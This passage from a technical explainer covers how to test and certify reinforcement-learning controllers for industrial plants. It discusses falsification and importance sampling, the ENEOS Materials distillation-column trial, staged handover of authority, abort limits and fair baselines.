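The same study shows that a poor result can come from the claimed safe set rather than the policy. For a simulated rocket that had to land without entering no-go zones, the original network's estimate yielded no set that was 99.99% safe. After the researchers retrained the estimate on the outcomes of simulated runs, they could certify a sizable set for the same policy.

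Sampling states gives a weaker result than sampling runs. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) uses the scenario approach to train a neural certificate, and guarantees that the certificate's conditions hold everywhere except in a very small set of states. Its bound on the probability of reaching the target safely applies only if the conditions hold in that set too, because trajectories that start outside the set can enter it later. In the faulty scalar loop, for example, the fault covers only 1.7% of the states between −6 and 6, but 3.8% of starts diverge.

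### Searching for failures deliberately

Falsification applies the worst-case search from the reactor section to a formal specification. The tester gives each run a robustness score, which is positive if the run satisfies the specification and negative if it does not. An optimizer then searches for starting states and inputs that lower the score.

*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) gives the example of a simulated car that must not exceed a speed of 120 in its first 20 seconds. Robustness is 120 minus the highest speed in that period, so a negative value is a violation. Full throttle at the first three of seven control points and none afterwards gives a top speed of 119.6 and a robustness of 0.4. Full throttle throughout gives 120.2 and −0.2. Random throttle and brake settings would rarely produce this violation.

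Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues had a large language model propose each input, based on the specification, the names of the signals and the results of earlier runs. On 14 of 21 benchmark specifications, it needed fewer simulations on average than existing tools. On six, it typically found a violation in the first simulation. Unlike a numerical optimizer, the language model has information before its first run, because a signal name such as "throttle" suggests how to exceed a speed limit.

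These results measure how well the search finds violations, not how reliable the controller is. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (2026) tests a neural network that levitates a magnet. It repeats its search ten times for each specification and reports how many repetitions found a violation. Even if all ten did, the controller might fail only once in a million ordinary runs. If none did, the zero-failure bound of 26% would apply only to the chance that another repetition of the same search finds a violation.

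To obtain a probability from a targeted search, the tester has to draw the samples from a known distribution and reweight them. In this method, called importance sampling, the tester draws more samples where failures are likely, then multiplies each result by the sample's probability density under normal conditions divided by its density in the test. Importance sampling is most useful for rare failures. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022) calculates that plain random sampling needs 10 billion simulations to estimate a one-in-a-million failure probability to within 1% of its value.

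Suppose the scalar loop's starting values normally have a standard deviation of 2, but the tester draws them with a standard deviation of 4. About 11.6% of the test runs then diverge, 70 times the true rate. A diverging run from x = 7 is about 50 times as likely in the test as in normal use, so it counts as 0.02 of a failure. With each failure weighted this way, the estimate averages 0.17%, the true rate, and the tester needs about 1/36 as many runs as plain sampling to reach the same precision.

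Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, combined a search for failures (falsification) with such weights. They note that falsification usually covers only a small part of the failing region. Their method first learns roughly where failures occur, then draws some samples from that region and the rest from the original distribution. The samples from the original distribution limit the size of the weights and let the test find failures outside the learned region.

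One test of importance sampling used a simulated quadrotor with 12 states and a conventional controller, which had to stay between two heights. The true failure probability was about 1.37%. With a million samples and a one-in-a-million chance that the bound was wrong, importance sampling gave an upper bound of 1.38%, compared with 1.43% for plain sampling. The improvement was small partly because these failures were not very rare and the learned region missed some of them. Calculating the weights also requires knowing how likely each starting state is in normal use, so an engineer who misjudges those likelihoods will get a precise estimate of the wrong probability.

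## A distillation column at ENEOS Materials: trials on a running plant

A tester with a simulator can run thousands of trials from random starting states, but a chemical company usually has one plant, which must keep making a saleable product during the test. Since 2022, a policy trained by reinforcement learning has controlled part of a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. It sets two valves on a distillation column that purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. JSR Corporation owned the business when the project began, and ENEOS Materials took it over in April 2022. Almost everything published about the case comes from these two companies and Yokogawa Electric, which supplied the control software.

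### Two valves that operators moved by hand

A distillation column heats a mixture to separate components that boil at different temperatures. Butadiene and the substances mixed with it have similar boiling points, so a fluctuating liquid level in the column can spoil the product. The column gets its heat from steam and waste heat. Using more waste heat saves steam, but this aim competes with keeping the level steady.

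Operators adjusted the two valves about every 15 minutes to balance these aims, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Yokogawa-sponsored article from 2026. The staff had tried to automate the job with the plant's distributed control system (DCS), which runs its ordinary control loops, and with advanced process control, which uses a predictive model to set targets for those loops. Neither worked, they explain in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*. Rain or snow could change the air temperature suddenly and upset the column, and an operator then had to step in.

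Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed the learning algorithm, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), in 2018. It uses a kernel, which measures how similar two situations are, to estimate the long-term reward of an action from its training data. "Factorial" means it evaluates each valve separately instead of every combination of positions. For two valves with ten positions each, that is 20 options instead of 100. The algorithm also limits how far each update can change the policy. According to Yokogawa (2022), the company tried FKDPP on a three-tank water rig in 2019 and on a simulated vinyl acetate plant in 2020.

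The butadiene project began in August 2020. Engineers built a dynamic model of the column in a plant simulator and trained the policy on it. They then checked the policy's commands against past operating data, including periods when problems had occurred. Experienced operators also judged its commands against live data. For six months, operators reviewed the policy's recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the DCS.

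The policy controlled both valves directly for 35 days (840 hours), from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Rule-based limits constrained its commands, and the plant's alarms and interlocks (automatic blocks on unsafe operations) stayed active. Operators could switch back to ordinary DCS operation at any time. Control Global reports that nobody took over manually and that the column made no product outside its specification. Yokogawa's 2022 statement was slightly weaker: "basically, no human intervention was required". A staff member later recalled several phone calls from operators asking whether they could stop the policy, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of.

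After a maintenance shutdown, the test resumed and continued for most of a year. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the policy kept the level stable while the outdoor temperature varied by about 40°C, and that it used 40% less steam than manual control. ENEOS Materials formally adopted the policy in March 2023. According to a manager at the company, by 2026 it had been in routine use for more than four years, through regular shutdowns, without any problem related to the model.

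### What the companies have not published

The companies' accounts don't include the recordings of level, temperatures, valve positions and steam flow behind these results. They also don't give the number and size of the disturbances, how often the rule-based limits overrode the policy, or the result of any test with extra gain or delay. The staff mention a range of ±5% around the target level, which they would like to narrow to ±2%, but they don't say how much of the time the level stayed within ±5%.

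The 40% saving may not apply to all the steam the column consumed, because Yokogawa defines the baseline in a footnote as the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level. The comparison with earlier manual operation also does not separate the policy's effect from those of changes in weather, feed and production rate.

An alternating trial would separate these effects. Suppose that daily steam use varies for such reasons with a standard deviation of 10%. If the plant ran the two controllers on four days each, in random order, the measured saving would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points, small enough to confirm a saving of 40%. To detect a saving of 5%, the plant would need about 32 days under each controller.

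The accounts also differ on whether the policy stayed the same. In its 2023 announcement, Yokogawa said that the same model could remain in use after engineers modified the plant during a shutdown. Its later interview with the staff describes a new, more stable version that started in April 2022. Both could be correct if they refer to different shutdowns. But if the model changed in April, the 840 hours and the following year tested different policies, so an engineer can't simply add them together.

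### What 840 hours can exclude

Hours without a failure give a bound much like the one for repeated trials. Suppose that failures occur at random at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of having none in T hours is e^(−λT), and setting this to 5% gives

λ = 3.0/T

| Time without a failure | Failure rate at most, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 840 hours | one per 280 hours (12 days) |
| 1 year | one per 2,920 hours (4 months) |
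| 4 years | one per 16 months |
| 30 years | one per 10 years |

A controller that failed once every 1,000 hours on average would still have a 43% chance of completing the 840-hour trial without a failure. Counting the policy's decisions instead of hours doesn't improve the bound. If the policy acted every 15 minutes, as the operators had, it made 3,360 decisions, and the same calculation gives a bound of one failure per 1,120 decisions, which is again one per 280 hours.

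The four-year figure is only a rough guide for ENEOS, because the company has published neither the total operating hours nor its definition of a model-related problem. The figure also assumes a constant failure rate, which is doubtful because the column is probably more likely to fail when a snowstorm coincides with an unusual feed than on a calm day. The tester should therefore count how often each kind of disturbance occurred. If the air temperature dropped sharply five times during the 35 days, five successful recoveries would still be consistent with a 45% failure rate per drop. A trial in January and February also provides no evidence about hot weather.

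### What a long run adds and leaves out

The year of operation after the trial covered all the seasons, daily changes in feed composition and the restart after maintenance. Simulators rarely include all of these, and on a running plant the tester doesn't have to guess how large they are or how they combine.

A long run does not show how a controller handles events that did not occur. The companies mention no stuck valve, failed level sensor or loss of steam while the policy was in control. Normal operation also shows little about how a controller recovers from a large upset. In the scalar loop, a year at one sample every 15 minutes would contain 35,040 samples. Random disturbances with a standard deviation of 0.5 would make the state vary with a standard deviation of about 0.58. The edge of the region of attraction, at 6.29, is almost 11 standard deviations away, so the year's record would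 look faultless even though a single push to 6.5 could make the loop diverge.

Japan's Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes addresses this gap in its *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (2021) by combining simulation with independent protection. The section on optimizing plant operation assumes that reinforcement learning uses a simulator, because measurements from the real plant cannot adequately cover conditions such as operation near equipment limits. It also assumes that a separate mechanism monitors the learned system's output, alongside the usual alarms and emergency shutdown system.

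The 2021 revision also clarified how AI assessment relates to traditional risk studies such as HAZOP, according to the Fire and Disaster Management Agency's *Revision of Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability*. In a HAZOP study, engineers go through a plant section by section and list what could deviate from normal, why, and with what result. A tester can choose upsets to simulate from this list, starting with those the plant has not experienced under the policy.

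### From recommendations to full authority

The guidelines use Yokogawa's butadiene project as an example, but they describe a system that only recommends settings, with humans deciding whether to use them. Direct control goes beyond what they describe. Keiichiro Kobuchi of Yokogawa, who proposed the project, and Masataka Masutani of JSR, who accepted the proposal, had both served on the committee that wrote the guidelines, so the guidelines are not an independent endorsement of the project.

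A cautious trial gives the policy more authority in stages:

| Stage | Who moves the valves | What the stage can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Recording recommendations | operators or the old controller | commands that jump, exceed limits or make no sense |
| Entering recommendations by hand | operators, when they agree | how the plant responds to accepted commands |
| One valve, narrow limits | the policy moves one valve | whether that loop is stable |
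| All valves, narrow limits | the policy | interactions between the loops |
| All valves, full range | the policy | behavior during large corrections |

The recording stage cannot test stability, because operators, rather than the policy, are correcting the plant. If they kept the scalar loop between −2 and 2, every recommendation would come from the range where the policy responds gently. At this stage, a policy with integral action also accumulates errors that its own commands are not correcting, so the software has to keep resetting the accumulated error to match the actual valve position.

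When operators enter the recommendations by hand, they filter out the ones they distrust and add some delay. ENEOS worked this way for six months, which helped the staff understand the policy. But this tested the operators and the policy together, so only direct control could show how the policy behaved on its own.

Starting with one valve limits the damage a faulty policy can do, but it can't replace a test with all the valves, as the spinning satellite with two actuators showed. The companies' accounts of the ENEOS project don't describe a stage in which the policy controlled only one valve.

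Another way to limit a policy's authority is to have it set targets for the existing controllers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes live trials of this approach on the cooling systems of two commercial buildings, run with the building-management company Trane Technologies. The policy used about 50 measurements to recommend setpoints, and the existing control sequence took over when the policy had no safe action available. The existing controllers still handled the fast corrections, but even this arrangement can oscillate if the policy changes targets too aggressively.

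### Small steps, then larger ones

Once the policy controls a valve, the tester can change a setpoint. The first step should be just large enough to stand out from normal variation. The tester tries it in both directions, then gradually increases the size and checks whether the responses keep the same shape. In the scalar loop, the shape stays the same for sustained disturbances up to 1.0. At 1.1, x begins to ripple between about 1.96 and 2.08, a mild sign that the loop's behavior has changed. Going straight from 0.9 to 1.5 would produce a ripple five times as large.

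In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Shallow Controllers*, Lawrence, Forbes and colleagues (2021) made such steps on a real two-tank rig. A pump moved water from a lower tank to an upper one, and the controller had to hold the upper tank's level. The policy was a PID controller with four adjustable weights, which reinforcement learning tuned on the rig in 30 to 50 minutes. A neural network estimated the long-term reward during training but did not control the pump.

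The researchers compared the learned settings with those from the SIMC tuning rule and Honeywell's automatic tuner, Accutune III. They moved the setpoint through 60, 65, 60 and 63 cm, holding each for four minutes. The integrated absolute error in the table adds up the size of the error over time, relative to the size of each step.

| Tuning method | Integrated absolute error | Overshoot | Settling time |
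|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (average of three experiments) | 39.3 | 6.4% | 127 s |
| SIMC | 47.7 | 7.8% | 215 s |
| Accutune III | 54.1 | 9.1% | 160 s |

The learned settings did best on all three measures, though their settling time varied between experiments, with a standard deviation of 39 seconds. A longer hold would have given stronger evidence of stability, because only about 25 seconds remained after the SIMC controller settled. Since the policy is linear within the pump's limits, one can also calculate its gain and phase margins from a model. On a model fitted to the rig, the largest value of |1/(1 + L)| averaged 1.32. A loop with this value has an upper gain margin of at least 4.1 and a phase margin of at least 44°.

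All the steps stayed within a range of 5 cm, so they provide little evidence about larger changes. *Aiding reinforcement learning for set point control* (2023) describes another pair of tanks where this could matter. The real upper tank could overflow, sending some of its water into the lower tank, but the simulated one could not. Small steps well below the rim would not have exposed this difference.

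### Loads and different operating conditions

Tests with setpoint steps do not replace tests with load disturbances. In a linear loop whose controller acts only on the error, the same transfer function L determines both responses. A neural network, however, can take the setpoint as a separate input, so it may follow a new setpoint well but respond badly to a colder feed. The tester can add a load disturbance to a valve command, as in the offset test, or change the feed's flow or temperature, using the same long holds in both directions.

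The tester should then repeat the steps at other throughputs. The heated tank from the reactor section, with its proportional controller, shows how the decay of oscillations can reveal a shrinking margin. The last column compares each temperature peak with the previous one on the same side.

| Flow, as a share of design | Gain margin | Size of each peak relative to the previous one |
|---|---|---|
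| 100% | 3.25 | 0.3% |
| 75% | 2.44 | 3% |
| 50% | 1.63 | 22% |
| 40% | 1.30 | 46% |

When a tester lowers the flow gradually, the oscillations start taking longer to die out well before the loop becomes unstable at 31%. As in the pendulum section, this warning sign is reliable only for small deviations.

### Abort limits and the return to the old controller

Before the first test under direct control, the engineers have to set an abort limit, the temperature at which the old controller takes over. It must leave the old controller enough time to act before the temperature reaches the alarm. If the policy supplies 60 kW too much power to the heated tank, the tank warms by up to 0.86 K per minute. Even if the old controller corrects the power immediately, the thermometer reading keeps rising for one more dead time, because warmer water is already in the pipe. The abort limit therefore has to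 be at least 0.9 K below the alarm at full flow, and at least 1.7 K below it at half flow, where the dead time is twice as long.

The old controller must also be able to recover the plant from the state in which it takes over. In the unstable plant from the opening section, the valve can't bring x back once it exceeds 5, so an abort limit of 6 would be useless.

Engineers can add a limit on overall performance. In simulation, the method in *Stability-Preserving Automatic Tuning of PID Control with Reinforcement Learning* returns to a baseline PID controller when the running cost exceeds a set multiple of a benchmark. This catches a controller that performs poorly without reaching any temperature or level limit. But the running cost may rise too slowly to catch a sudden failure, so the plant needs fixed limits as well. Lawrence and colleagues also kept a set of PID parameters known to stabilize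 their tanks. Their software could switch to these if the learned parameters tracked the setpoint too poorly, so that the next step would start from a steady state.

A rate limit restricts how far a valve can move per minute. It gives operators time to react, but it also slows the policy's corrections and can make a loop unstable. Testers should therefore use the same rate limit, and the same versions of any other rules that override the policy, in the simulator and on the plant, and record every time one takes effect. If ENEOS's rule-based limits intervened often, the 840-hour trial tested those rules as much as the policy.

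The return should also be bumpless, meaning the valve does not jump when the controllers change over. Suppose the heated tank's old controller was supplying 500 kW before the trial, and the policy now supplies 560 kW because the feed is colder. If the old controller resumes at 500 kW, the tank starts to cool at 0.86 K per minute. To prevent this, the software can continually adjust the old controller's accumulated error during the trial so that its output matches the actual power. A PID controller that calculates changes in the command, as on the two-tank rig, avoids the jump if it starts from the last command sent to the plant. Testers should practice the return at steady state, then during a moderate disturbance, before they rely on it in an emergency.

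### Pass criteria and a fair baseline

The tester should choose the pass criteria before seeing any results. The Liaison Council similarly asks developers who tolerate some misjudgments in testing to set and record the criterion in advance. For a step test, the criteria could be an overshoot below 10%, an integrated error and settling time no greater than the old controller's, and oscillations in which each peak is less than a quarter of the previous one. The tester has to run the old controller through the same steps and loads, in random order, because the plant's condition may change during the day.

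A recent trial shows how much the choice of criterion matters. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that ran the heating network of a research factory at the Technical University of Darmstadt. Every three minutes, the policy decided how to operate a boiler, a heat store and two units that produce both heat and electricity from gas. If the temperature in a buffer tank left its permitted range (45 to 85°C during production), the conventional rule-based controller took over until the temperature was back in range.

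The table compares the two controllers over 90 simulated days and three days on the real network.

| Measure | Rules, simulated | Policy, simulated | Rules, real | Policy, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (cents/kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall below target temperature (K) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency | 69.7% | 72.1% | 74.7% | 72.4% |
| Average run of the heat-and-power units (hours) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
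| CO₂ emissions (g/kWh) | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |

Lademann and colleagues conclude that the policy was stable in both settings. In simulation, it beat the rules on every measure except the length of the runs. On the real network, it did worse than the rules on every measure except emissions, and its temperature shortfall was more than three times as large as theirs. The policy would therefore pass a test of stable operation alone, but not one that also required it to match the existing controller.

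The researchers had calibrated the simulator with real data. Its electricity and gas totals over two days were within 6% and 5% of the measured values, but this was not accurate enough to predict the temperature shortfall. Small differences on the real network, such as the one in run length, could be due to chance, because each controller ran for only three days and started from different conditions. The results also include any periods when the rule-based controller took over from the policy. Testers should report the number and length of such takeovers separately, because a good fallback controller can make a poor policy look better than it is.

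Testing has to continue after adoption. The Japanese guidelines, in their section on detecting abnormal conditions, call for new accuracy checks after every large repair. They also warn that removing or modifying neighboring equipment can change a unit's exposure to sun and wind, which matters at ENEOS because the column is sensitive to the weather. After each shutdown, engineers can repeat the small steps in both directions and compare the responses with earlier recordings before returning the policy to full authority.
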